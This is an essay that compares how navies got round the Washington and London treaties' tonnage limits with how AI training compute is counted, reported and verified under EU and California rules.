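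Even the items that did count had no fixed weights. In January 1931 Commander Bellairs, a member of Parliament, asked the Admiralty how it interpreted the definition and whether other navies did the same. According to Hansard (1931), the official record of Parliament, the Admiralty replied that the Royal Navy allowed 320 pounds for each man and his belongings, a standard number of rounds for each gun, and enough provisions for the ship's intended service. It did not know what any other navy allowed. At 320 pounds a head, a crew of 700 weighs 100 tons. Fifty more shells for each of eight 8-inch guns, at about 256 pounds a shell, would add 46 tons. Each navy could make such choices in its own favour and change a cruiser's declared tonnage by one or two per cent without making a false declaration.

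Some navies went further and designed around the definition. A ship's torpedo defences were layers of compartments along the hull that absorbed an explosion. Naval Gazing's author, discussing the article with readers, mentions the trick of keeping them dry most of the time, because a navy didn't have to count liquid that the compartments did not normally hold. One reader adds, without giving a source, that the US Navy relabelled half the ammunition storage of a cruiser class as an emergency reserve.

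The treaties also used more than one kind of ton. Ships already complete in 1922 kept the displacement their navy had assigned them under its own system. In 1929 the government told Parliament that the official Navy List showed standard displacement only for ships completed since the treaty (Hansard, 1929). The member who had asked expected the new measure to reduce the recorded tonnage of pre-war ships considerably. For submarines, the 1930 treaty excluded lubricating oil, fresh water and ballast water from displacement, as well as fuel (NavWeaps).

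### Counting the operations in a training run

Training compute is approximately 6 × parameters × tokens. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter, for a total of six. The formula leaves out some smaller groups of operations, chiefly those that relate each token to the others in a long text.

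DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, makes a good example because the company published figures that leading American developers usually keep secret. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

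That is a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold. The first figure is correct because idle parameters add no computation, but a regulator who knew only the model's total size could overestimate the compute by a factor of 18.

The other common method multiplies the hours the chips ran by their rated speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training on Nvidia's H800. Dividing the first method's estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by that time gives about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip. This is roughly 35% of the H800's rated speed with 16-bit numbers, but only 17% with the 8-bit numbers that DeepSeek used for most of the work. An outsider who knew the chip-hours, used the 8-bit rating and assumed the chips achieved 40% of it would get 7.6 ×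 10^24 FLOP, more than double the first estimate. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept either method and call for an estimate accurate to within 30%.

Both methods count only the operations that someone has decided to include. The table below adds items, one at a time, to DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. The second and third rows use chip-hours that DeepSeek published and assume that the chips kept up their pre-training pace. The remaining additions are hypothetical and include synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for training, and a "teacher", a model whose outputs another model learns from. Writing a token requires only the forward pass, so it takes two operations per parameter instead of six.

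| Added to DeepSeek-V3's pre-training | Extra FLOP | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Training on longer texts, and V3's fine-tuning and other post-training | 1.5 × 10^23 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning for R1, the reasoning model built on V3, and its forerunner | 1.8 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Five trillion synthetic tokens from a model like V3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
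| The same tokens from a larger teacher, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 4.1 × 10^24 | 7.3 × 10^24 |
| Those tokens and the teacher's own training | 4.2 × 10^25 | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| Failed and exploratory runs as large as the final one | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.6 × 10^24 |

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and is rewarded for successful attempts, added only about 5% here, but it has since grown. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented reinforcement learning as using about as much compute as pre-training, which would double the total. The largest change in the table comes from counting the teacher's own training, which raises the total almost fourteenfold and puts it above the EU threshold, although the finished model is the same.

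It is harder to decide whether to count failed runs and other experiments. DeepSeek said that its published chip-hours left out earlier research and experiments. Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on such work rather than the final training of released models. Counting this compute would penalise developers for experimenting, much as counting fuel toward tonnage would have penalised navies that needed range. But if it is left out, a developer can use a lot of compute to find the best method and declare only the run that used it.

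The EU and California answer some of these questions differently. The EU column follows the AI Act and its Recital 111, which counts compute from activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment.

| Item | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Counted | Counted |
| Reinforcement learning | Counted, though not by name | Counted by name |
| Generating synthetic data | Counted by name | Not mentioned |
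| Failed or exploratory runs | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| A teacher model's own training | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Kind of arithmetic | Floating-point operations | Integer or floating-point operations |

The difference most likely to matter is how the rules treat synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model on the five trillion tokens from Llama. Under the EU's rule the total is about 1.06 × 10^25, just over the threshold, but under a rule worded like California's the developer could argue that it is still 6.5 × 10^24. The last row matters less for now because developers rarely train large models in integer arithmetic, but the EU's rule, read literally, would count almost none of the compute in such a run.

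Neither law mentions failed runs, and the EU's phrase "used for its training" does not easily cover a run that produced some other model. Leaving such runs out is probably fair to developers, but it makes their figures harder to check. An outsider may be able to learn how many chips a company has and how much electricity they use, but would need the company's own records to work out how much of the computing went to the final run, to experiments and to serving customers.

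### Overweight ships

The naval treaties had the same difficulty. Under the 1922 treaty, a signatory that built a new capital ship or carrier had to tell the others the ship's standard displacement, length, beam and draught (the depth of the hull below the waterline), first as planned and again at completion. The treaty did not require this notice for cruisers that a signatory built for itself, and it did not let anyone inspect a ship.

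Draught was the most useful of these figures for a suspicious rival. A ship that weighs more than its owner says must float lower, because each extra ton displaces about 35 cubic feet of sea water. *Gorizia*, an Italian cruiser of the *Zara* class, had an official displacement of 10,000 tons. *Italian cruiser Gorizia*, an article on the fan-edited Military Wiki, gives 11,683 tons standard and 14,301 at full load. The ship was about 600 feet long and 68 feet wide. If the hull filled about 70% of that rectangle at the waterline, each extra foot of draught supported about 800 tons, so the undeclared 1,683 tons lowered the ship by about two feet. Fuel and the rest of a full load lowered it by another three. An attaché on the quay could easily have mistaken an overweight cruiser for a lighter one with full tanks.

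The table gives the best-known cases, with some British and American ships for comparison. Most of the actual tonnages come from later naval histories, which can differ from one another by several hundred tons, especially for the Japanese ships.

| Ship | Official figure or limit (tons) | Actual standard displacement (tons) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mogami* (Japan) | 8,500 declared | About 11,200 | +32% |
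| *Gorizia*, *Zara* class (Italy) | 10,000 declared | 11,683 | +17% |
| *Bismarck* (Germany) | 35,000 declared | About 41,000 | +17% |
| *Littorio* (Italy) | 35,000 declared | About 40,700 | +16% |
| *Myoko* (Japan) | 10,000 declared | About 11,000 | +10% |
| *Lexington* (United States) | 33,000 declared | 36,000 | +9% |
| *Kent*, after refit (Britain) | 10,000 limit | About 10,600 | +6% |
| *North Carolina* (United States) | 35,000 limit | 36,600 | +5% |
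| *Nelson* (Britain) | 35,000 limit | 33,300 | −5% |
| *Pensacola* (United States) | 10,000 limit | 9,100 | −9% |

Of these cases, the Italian and Japanese cruisers are the clearest examples of a government giving a false figure while bound by a treaty. The United States, by contrast, openly claimed that the 3,000 tons the treaty allowed for modernising old ships also applied to *Lexington*, a carrier converted from an unfinished battlecruiser. *North Carolina* joined the fleet in 1941, after the treaties had lapsed. Germany had never signed them but had accepted their limits through separate agreements with Britain.

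Rivals found out in different ways, and often late. In a widely repeated account, a fuel explosion damaged *Gorizia* in August 1936, during the Spanish Civil War, and the ship had to enter dry dock at the British base of Gibraltar. Dockyard staff reportedly worked out that it was well over 10,000 tons. This is plausible, because anyone who can measure the whole hull can calculate the ship's weight at any draught. But most versions of the story are second-hand and lack the dockyard's own measurements, so it is best treated as probable.

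Judging a ship's tonnage from the outside was harder. British naval constructors doubted that Japan could fit *Mogami*'s guns and speed into 8,500 tons, but they couldn't weigh the ship. For *Bismarck*, Germany declared a draught that was consistent with its false tonnage. According to the historian Wesley Wark, British naval planners concluded from the shallow draught that Germany was preparing to fight in the Baltic. The check that the treaties relied on had failed, and the false draught also misled Britain about German intentions.

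A government that suspected cheating could do little about it. The 1922 treaty had no procedure for complaints. A signatory could ask for a conference or give notice that it would leave, but either could easily have done more harm than a few cruisers over the weight limit. In the late 1930s Britain was also trying to bring Italy and Germany into the 1936 limits, and a public accusation would not have helped that effort.

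Britain appears to have exceeded the limit too. The naval historian H. Trevor Lenton estimates that *Kent* weighed around 10,600 tons after its refit and doubts that the Admiralty ever told the government about such excesses. The historian Leo Marriott writes that the five powers unofficially accepted up to 300 tons of excess from refits. To object to a 17% excess, Britain would have had to argue that 6% was negligible.

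### What the extra tons were worth

The cheating arguably gained little. Extra weight did not save the *Zara* class, which lost three of its four ships in one night in March 1941 to a British fleet with battleships, aircraft and radar. Unplanned excess could make a ship worse, because a hull that floats too low has part of its side armour under water. Nobody could hide an entire ship. Naval Gazing estimates that a navy could conceal perhaps 30% of excess weight by reporting false draughts, and that beyond this the cheating became increasingly obvious. It concludes that Japan ignored the tonnage rules when it wanted to, but that the treaty still restricted the number of ships and, to a reasonable extent, their size.

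The argument is weaker when the comparison is with a rival that kept to the limit. American designers were so careful that *Pensacola* came out 900 tons under it, with side armour too thin to stop 8-inch shells. *Gorizia*, supposedly built to the same limit, was 28% heavier than *Pensacola*. The four *Mogamis* together weighed about 10,800 tons more than declared, which exceeded the declared weight of a fifth ship, at a time when the 1930 treaty capped Japan's total cruiser tonnage.

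Small excesses in weight also mattered because the powers had bargained over small percentages. At Washington, Japan wanted a fleet 70% as large as the American one, which it calculated it needed in the western Pacific, but had to accept 60%. A Japanese fleet that was 17% overweight throughout would have reached 70%. Japan could not do this with battleships, since the treaty stopped it from building new ones. But its 1930 allowance for heavy-gunned cruisers was 60% of the American figure, and if all those ships had been as overweight as *Myoko*, the true ratio would have been about 66%.

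A 17% error would matter much less for training compute. With the scaling exponent of 0.15 that DeepMind's 2022 results imply, even 30% more compute reduces the removable part of a model's loss by only about 4%. A developer would have to understate its compute severalfold to gain much, but it might be able to do so undetected. Inspectors could have used a battleship's waterline to tell that it weighed three times its declared tonnage, but a finished model's size and behaviour give only a loose idea of how much computation went into it.

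### Who can check a FLOP figure

Usually only the developer now knows how much compute a training run used. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US order of 2023 and the British system of voluntary testing all relied on figures that developers reported themselves. None of the three had an independent technical way to confirm that a figure was accurate or that a developer had disclosed every relevant run. The European Commission can now demand documents, and could recalculate a total from the stated parameter and token counts, but those numbers also come from the developer. Employees may be the best check for now, because a large training run needs many people and SB 53 protects those who report serious dangers.

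Cloud companies hold the most useful outside evidence. Their billing records already show which chips a customer used, for how long, and how the chips were connected. Ansari rates the use of these records as ready, but each company's records cover only its own customers, and no cloud company has records of work a developer does in its own data centre. Software can also distinguish training from other work by patterns in power and network use. In one set of tests it was right 95% of the time across ten model designs, but no one has systematically tested it against a customer who is trying to disguise the work.

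Electricity use is a coarser measure. A meter or a satellite's infrared camera can show that a large data centre is running, and the power it draws limits how much computation it can do. But neither instrument can show whether the chips are training a model or simulating the climate, and Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

The most direct way to measure training compute would be a meter inside the chip. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and the owner can access them through the chip's firmware (its built-in control software). Other designs would spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip or put a separate supervising processor in a tamper-proof case. Neither exists as a working product. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and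 another four years before enough chips would have the meters. A treaty signed in 2026 that depended on them might not be fully checkable until the early or mid-2030s.

How good the evidence has to be depends on who is checking whom. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) separates two nuclear precedents that writers on AI often conflate. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear programmes to detect any diversion of material to weapons. Arms-control treaties set out how rival states may check each other's forces, sometimes through very intrusive inspections and sometimes entirely from a distance. The EU's regime is nearer to the IAEA's inspections. A compute cap between the United States and China would need both kinds of checking, and Panda and McKeon expect politics to be a larger obstacle than technology, as it was with nuclear weapons.

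So far those two governments have agreed only to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, both announced in September 2026. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, these arrangements have no means of verification or enforcement.

### What inspectors would also learn

Better monitoring might not make an agreement easier to reach. In August 2026 Mark Daley argued in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence policy, that each gain in assurance about a rival's computing may also expose something valuable. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China declare and monitor every training run above a set size. To confirm that a run stayed under the limit, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. The answers could also show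 them how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do military work and how a leading laboratory trains its models.

The argument builds on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control is rare. A state needs enough transparency to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the rival's enemy could exploit in a war. In a simplified form, suppose T is the amount of access that an agreement grants:

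T(assurance) ≤ T ≤ T(security)

T(assurance) is the least access that would let each side detect serious cheating, and T(security) is the most access each side can grant without endangering itself. If T(assurance) exceeds T(security), no level of access satisfies both conditions, and the two sides will not reach an agreement even if both would prefer mutual restraint to a race.

Battleships fell between the two limits because T(assurance) was very low. Anyone could count them in harbour, so the powers of 1922 needed no inspectors and gave away few secrets. In return, they had to tolerate cheating of 10% to 30% in the weight of individual ships. An inspector allowed to dock and measure foreign cruisers would have caught the *Zaras*, but would also have learned where their armour was thin. It is hard to imagine any of the five navies agreeing to that.

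Daley places computing between two cases that Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have compared, missile silos and biological weapons. Silos are large, fixed and easy to tell apart from civilian buildings. Biological weapons are at the other extreme because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a pathogen, in a factory full of legitimate trade secrets. A large cluster of AI chips is easy to see, but its use is ambiguous because permitted research, commercial services and military projects may share it.

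Daley's proposed remedy is "filterability": monitoring should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected side should be able to confirm what information left the building. Cryptography might allow a chip to prove that a run stayed below a limit without revealing the model or the method. Daley himself considers it conjecture whether this would work against a determined state. Even a series of yes-or-no reports could reveal how often a laboratory trains new models, particularly if a rival combines them with satellite images and data on hiring and power use. Rivals can also store today's reports and analyse them later with better AI. Tools that would make cheating easier to detect would therefore also reduce how much access each side could safely grant.

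A coarse limit can be verified with less precise inspection. A treaty that only needs to distinguish 10^24 FLOP from 10^25 can tolerate errors that would have ruined a naval bargain over 60% versus 70%. Inspectors still have to find undeclared data centres, which are comparable to a hidden battleship rather than a few hundred unrecorded tons. Hidden sites also raise the question of how many inspections are enough, which was disputed in the negotiations over nuclear tests. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept, not a seismologist's calculation. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

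## How naval competition moved into the categories left open

The 1922 treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit the number of cruisers, and it set no specific limits on submarines or destroyers. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference* (Costlow, 2022) quotes Secretary of State Hughes telling the delegates that the treaty "absolutely ends" the race in naval armaments. By early 1925 four of the five signatories were building cruisers up to the new ceiling, and the United States joined them in October 1926.

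### The treaty cruiser

The cruiser limits came from ships that navies already had or were designing. In 1915 Britain ordered the *Hawkins* class to protect distant trade routes. These ships carried seven 7.5-inch guns and displaced a little under 10,000 tons, and Britain did not want a larger foreign type to outclass them. American designers had spent the two years before the conference working on 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns and were convinced that anything smaller wasn't worth building. The delegates also wanted to keep cruisers well below battleships in power. Before the First World War, navies had built armoured cruisers of about 15,000 tons with guns of up to 10 inches, and without a ceiling they could have built such ships again to get around the halt on capital ships.

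A 1931 article from the U.S. Naval Institute nevertheless called the limits "arbitrary". Its author argued that the war had shown the value of small, fast cruisers with 6-inch guns and very large battlecruisers, but gave European navies no reason to build anything in between. Both accounts can be true, since the negotiators took their numbers from real ships and designs but chose them to suit what Britain owned and the United States wanted, rather than because 10,000 tons was the best size for a cruiser.

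The ceiling then became the standard size. A captain with 6-inch guns might meet a ship with 8-inch guns, and a navy that built a smaller cruiser saved money but did not earn the right to build more, because there was no cap on total cruiser tonnage. According to the 1931 article, the US Navy wanted treaty cruisers partly "because they are the biggest and most powerful ships allowed in their class", and partly because other navies had them.

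The table shows how many cruisers with roughly 8-inch guns each power laid down (began building), based on the dates usually given in naval reference works.

| Year | British Empire | Japan | United States | France | Italy | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1923 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1924 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 1925 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 1926 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
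| 1927 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 1928 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 1929 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1930 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 1931 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 1932–35 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 15 | 12 | 18 | 7 | 7 | 59 |

From 1922 to 1929 the five navies laid down 45 of these cruisers and only two capital ships, the British *Nelson* and *Rodney*. Japan's first four cruisers were designed at a little over 7,000 tons, with six guns each. Nearly all the others were designed close to the 10,000-ton limit.

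The United States started late because Congress was slow to pay. In 1925 the head of the US Navy, Admiral Eberle, recommended cruisers of the maximum size. Congress authorised eight but at first funded only two, according to the historian Roger Dingman (U.S. Naval Institute, 2010). In February 1927 the British Empire had eleven cruisers under construction, Japan six and the United States two (Hansard, 1927). After the Geneva conference failed that summer, the Americans started six more within a year and a half, and in 1929 Congress authorised another fifteen. The London treaty of 1930 then reduced the planned American total from 23 to 18, and Britain dropped three planned ships (Hansard, 1930).

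The ceiling worked badly for Britain, the country that most wanted small cruisers. It wanted about seventy cruisers in all, most of them small. A parliamentary answer in July 1930 listed how many cruisers with guns of 6.1 inches or less each power had laid down since 1918: thirteen for Japan, eight for the United States, four each for France and Italy, and none for the British Empire (Hansard, 1930).

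Britain had stopped building 6-inch cruisers partly because it still had plenty from the war. A minister said in 1924 that, not counting ships then planned, the Empire would have 28 light cruisers less than fifteen years old in 1929 and Japan 19 (Hansard (1924)). Britain also couldn't afford to match the foreign 8-inch ships and build a large number of smaller ones. A treaty cruiser cost roughly £2 million. In 1927 and 1928 Britain tried to economise with *York* and *Exeter*, which had six 8-inch guns instead of eight and displaced about 8,300 tons. It returned to 6-inch ships only when the 1930 treaty limited everyone else's 8-inch ones.

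Treaty cruisers also affected the design of other ships. The 1931 article argued that each type of warship forces rival navies to build a type that can beat it. Most aircraft carriers could neither outrun nor outgun a treaty cruiser, so they would need heavier guns or an escort. Destroyers would grow because they now had a larger target for their torpedoes. Only a battlecruiser could reliably hunt treaty cruisers, and the author counted just seven in the world. He therefore expected navies to replace each 35,000-ton battleship with two ships of about 16,000 tons, one of them fast enough to catch cruisers. In 1926, French designers had sketched a similar ship of 17,500 tons to hunt Italian treaty cruisers. Nobody built one, and when the powers returned to battleships in the 1930s, they mostly built them at 35,000 tons or more. Still, the author was right that a limit on one type of ship could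 raise spending on several others.

### Submarines and large destroyers

At the Washington Conference, Britain proposed abolishing submarines and France refused. France had accepted a third of the American tonnage in capital ships and saw submarines as a cheap way for a weaker navy to threaten a stronger one. Without limits on submarines, Britain would not accept limits on the small ships that hunted them, so the conference left both categories open.

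France used this freedom more fully than any other country. It built 31 submarines of the 1,500-ton *Redoutable* type, and in 1927 it began *Surcouf*, a 2,880-ton submarine with two 8-inch guns in a turret. These were the largest guns the treaty allowed on any warship other than a capital ship. France also built 32 very large destroyers between the wars. The first six, begun in 1922 and 1923, displaced about 2,100 tons each, compared with about 1,100 to 1,300 for a typical British destroyer at the time. A later French class exceeded 40 knots on trials.

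Japan planned to use smaller ships to offset its inferiority in battleships. Its admirals expected the American fleet to cross the Pacific and intended to sink part of it with submarines and night torpedo attacks before the main battle. The *Fubuki* class of destroyers, begun in 1926, carried six 5-inch guns in enclosed mountings and nine torpedo tubes on about 1,700 tons. Most foreign destroyers of the time had four guns and no enclosed mountings. *Building of Warships*, a 1925 newspaper report in Papers Past, put Japan's current construction at nine cruisers, 23 destroyers and 28 submarines. The United States had authorised nine cruisers, 12 destroyers and 15 submarines, but many of them took years to build.

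### Carriers from cancelled battleships

The treaty limited aircraft carriers from the start, but the limits were much higher than the carrier tonnage any navy had. The United States was allowed 135,000 tons, and in 1922 it had one carrier, a slow converted coal ship of under 13,000 tons. The treaty also let each navy build up to two carriers of 33,000 tons each and use the hulls of capital ships that it would otherwise have had to scrap.

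The United States converted two unfinished battlecruisers, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, into aircraft carriers. Japan chose the battlecruisers *Akagi* and *Amagi*, then substituted the battleship *Kaga* after an earthquake wrecked *Amagi* in 1923. The treaty's schedule of Japanese ships to be scrapped, reproduced by the online library ibiblio, lists all three with an age of zero because none was complete. France converted an unfinished battleship. Britain converted two fast, lightly armoured ships that had served in the First World War.

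These conversions gave the American and Japanese navies far larger and faster carriers than they would probably have ordered from scratch. In the early 1920s, nobody had shown that such ships could sink a battleship at sea, and few legislatures would have paid for an unproven 33,000-ton ship. The battlecruiser hulls were already partly paid for, and they had room for a long flight deck and engines for 30 knots or more. Two ships of this size used about half of the American allowance, leaving less for later, smaller carriers.

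Japan then looked for a way to build carriers outside its total. The 1922 treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons built to operate aircraft, so smaller carriers did not count toward the total. *Akagi* and *Kaga*, declared at 26,900 tons each, had used two-thirds of Japan's 81,000 tons. In November 1929 Japan began *Ryujo*, a carrier designed at about 8,000 tons. Five months later the London treaty extended the definition to carriers of any size, so *Ryujo* would count. A small ship no longer had an advantage, so the navy added a second hangar to double the number of aircraft on board. The hangar made the ship top-heavy and raised its real weight above 10,000 tons.

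### Germany's pocket battleships

Germany was not a party to the Washington treaty. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles let it replace its old battleships with armoured ships of up to 10,000 tons. The victors presumably expected slow coastal defence ships, since nobody could fit a real battleship into that weight, but they did not limit the calibre of the guns.

The German navy began *Deutschland* in February 1929 and two similar ships in 1931 and 1932. Each exceeded 10,000 tons, carried six 11-inch guns, and had diesel engines for long range and a speed of about 28 knots. Newspapers called them pocket battleships. They outgunned every treaty cruiser, because the Washington powers had limited cruisers to 8-inch guns, and they were faster than almost every battleship. Under the Washington definition, *Deutschland*'s guns would have made it a capital ship, and it was too small to be worth building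 as one.

The German design exploited the combination of two agreements. A ship slightly stronger than a cruiser would have had little value in 1914, when Britain had a squadron of battlecruisers to chase it. By 1929 the Washington powers had stopped building battlecruisers, and their newest large ships were cruisers, which Germany knew could not carry guns larger than 8 inches.

France responded to Germany's *Deutschland* in 1932 with *Dunkerque*, a fast battleship of 26,500 tons with 13-inch guns. Italy began two 35,000-ton battleships in 1934, and France responded with one of its own the next year. The Washington treaty had allowed both countries to build replacement battleships since 1927, but neither had done so until Germany built *Deutschland*. The three German ships of that class, which complied with the Versailles treaty at least on paper, therefore did much to restart battleship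 construction in Europe.

### Cruisers and small ships after 1930

Japan's twelve heavy cruisers, those with guns above 6.1 inches, filled its quota for that type under the London treaty of 1930. Japan could still replace about 51,000 tons of old light cruisers, enough for six ships of 8,500 tons, and it laid down the first, *Mogami*, in October 1931. The ship carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns, far more than any earlier light cruiser, and its declared weight was well below its true weight.

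The United States answered with the *Brooklyn* class, also with fifteen 6-inch guns, and began seven of them in 1934 and 1935. Despite the limit on calibre, these ships could match heavy cruisers in weight of fire. A 6-inch shell weighed about 130 pounds and each gun could fire at least eight a minute, so the fifteen guns could fire 15,600 pounds a minute. The nine 8-inch guns on a recent American heavy cruiser each fired a 260-pound shell three or four times a minute, for a total of 7,000 to 9,400 pounds. The 8-inch shell still pierced thicker armour and flew further.

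Britain again had to abandon a plan for small ships. It had begun building cruisers of 5,000 to 7,000 tons to get as many as possible from its total tonnage, but after Japan and the United States moved to cruisers with fifteen guns, it switched to the *Southampton* class, of about 9,100 tons with twelve guns. Britain made the switch because its small cruisers would have had to face large foreign ones, even though the limit on total tonnage favoured small ships by making each large one use up tonnage that could have gone to several smaller ones.

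Japan had designed the *Mogami* class so that it could later replace the triple 6.1-inch turrets with twin 8-inch ones. It made the change in 1939 and 1940, after the treaties had expired, and completed the last two ships in the programme with 8-inch guns. When Japan and the United States went to war in December 1941, each had 18 heavy cruisers, although Japan's quota had been 12.

The 1930 treaty also exempted surface warships of up to 600 tons from all limits. Japan designed a 535-ton torpedo boat with three 5-inch guns and four torpedo tubes, close to the armament of a destroyer more than twice its weight. It planned twenty but finished only four to the original design, because one of them capsized in 1934. France and Italy also built torpedo boats of nominally about 600 tons, and Britain built patrol ships just under that weight.

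Ships of up to 2,000 tons were also exempt if they made no more than 20 knots, carried no torpedoes and had at most four guns above 3 inches, none of them above 6.1 inches. The US Navy built two 2,000-ton gunboats, *Erie* and *Charleston*, with four 6-inch guns each and a speed of 20 knots. Japan made more valuable use of the unlimited categories by building submarine tenders and other support ships that its dockyards could quickly turn into aircraft carriers. Three of them became carriers between 1940 and 1942.

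Navies did not use every gap in the treaties. The 1930 treaty let a navy fit flight decks to up to a quarter of its cruiser tonnage, and the 1931 article called one such American design, with eight 6-inch guns and a small group of aircraft, the best all-round cruiser yet conceived. But no navy built one. The US Navy seems to have decided that such a ship would be both a poor cruiser and a poor carrier.

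### Huntington's theory of displaced competition

The American political scientist Samuel Huntington set out a general theory of these shifts in *Arms Races* (1958). He divided arms races into quantitative ones, in which states build more of the same weapons, and qualitative ones, in which they replace old weapons with better types. He argued that disarmament agreements seldom disarm anyone, and instead exclude certain weapons from the competition and move it elsewhere. A limit on numbers encourages states to improve their weapons, and a limit on improvement encourages them to build more.

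The naval treaties test this prediction well because they limited different ships in different ways.

| Ships and period | Total limit | Per-ship limit | What navies did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships, 1922–36 | Yes | Yes | Modernised old ships and moved money to other types |
| Cruisers, 1922–30 | No | Yes | Built many ships close to the ceiling |
| Cruisers of the three largest navies, 1930–36 | Yes | Yes | Put more guns on each ship and planned for later conversion |
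| Destroyers and submarines, 1922–30 | No | None of practical importance | Built larger and better-armed types |
| Ships of up to 600 tons, from 1930 | No | Yes | Fitted near-destroyer armaments into the permitted weight |

The cruiser rows fit the theory best. The Washington treaty capped the size and guns of each cruiser but not the number of cruisers, so the powers competed in numbers. Once the London treaty capped the total, they competed in the number of guns on each ship. In a 1987 reprint of Huntington's essay, an editor's table that draws on the judgement of Charles Fairbanks and others classes the Anglo-American naval race as purely quantitative between 1922 and 1930. Huntington's rule predicts this because the Washington treaty left cruiser numbers open, even though the treaty is famous for limiting numbers.

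The theory also suggests how a compute cap might fail. Like the cruiser clause, most of the proposed caps set no limit on numbers, so they would encourage developers to train many models just below the ceiling. But although two treaty cruisers could usually beat one, it's less clear that two models trained at the cap are more dangerous than one.

Huntington also thought that a race in quality was safer than a race in numbers. In a race for numbers, the richer or more determined state pulls steadily ahead, the burden on taxpayers grows, and governments stir up public hostility to justify the expense. In a race for quality, each new type of weapon gives the weaker state a fresh start, which moves the two sides back towards equality. Such a race also need not cost more, since new weapons replace old ones. His example is HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906 that made earlier ones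 obsolete. British naval spending fell from £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09. However, the Admiralty also scrapped many old ships and brought distant squadrons home in those years, which must account for part of the saving.

The record of the 1920s and 1930s supports this part of the theory less well. Britain and the United States competed in numbers of cruisers for most of a decade and then settled the matter by treaty, while the United States and Japan competed increasingly in quality after 1930 and went to war. Japan knew it could not match American numbers, so it was developing long-range oxygen-fuelled torpedoes and, from 1937, building battleships with 18-inch guns. This makes it doubtful that the American–Japanese race of 1934 to 1941 was quantitative, as the editor's table classes it, although that classification would fit the theory. With so few cases, relations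 between the countries probably mattered more than the kind of race.

Fairbanks and Abram Shulsky later argued that arms limits displace competition, and many writers have since applied this lesson to the Washington treaty. Costlow includes it among his five lessons and quotes the historian Stephen Roskill's judgment that the conference ensured "a substantial increase in the size and armament" of one class of ship. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2012) likewise argues that the 1922 cuts redirected the competition. Cruisers became larger and more numerous after the treaty, but partly for other reasons.

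### What the treaties caused

Contemporary figures exaggerated the treaty's effect because they started the count too early. In April 1925 the head of the Admiralty told Parliament that the five powers had laid down 41 cruisers since the Armistice of November 1918: 19 by Japan, ten by the United States, five each by the British Empire and France, and two by Italy (Hansard (1925)). By the usual construction dates, all ten American ships and nine of the Japanese ones predate the treaty. He also counted 197 new destroyers, but many were American ships that Congress had funded during the war. The newspaper report of 1925 compared eleven new ships in Britain with 334 elsewhere, using the same starting date.

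Navies would probably have built larger cruisers even without the treaty. Britain had built the *Hawkins* class, the United States had 10,000-ton designs, and Japanese designers were working on an 8-inch cruiser before the conference met. The treaty's main effect was to make one size the standard. It may also have kept cruisers smaller, since the American heavy cruisers begun in 1941, when no limit applied, displaced about 13,600 tons. Roskill's verdict therefore leaves out part of the effect. The ceiling encouraged Britain to build up to 10,000 tons, but it also stopped Japan from openly building at 14,000.

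The growth in submarines and large destroyers owed more to the war, in which German submarines had nearly cut off Britain's supplies, than to the treaty. The treaty gave France and Japan another reason to build them, because neither could improve its position in battleships. Carriers were also already in development, and Britain and Japan had both begun purpose-built ones before the conference. The treaty sped up their arrival and made them much larger.

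Other ships make little sense without the treaties, such as *Ryujo*, designed at 8,000 tons, a 535-ton boat with a destroyer's guns, and a cruiser built with a heavy cruiser's hull but not given heavy guns until years later. The treaties affected design most clearly where they drew a sharp line between two categories and a navy had already used up its allowance in one of them.

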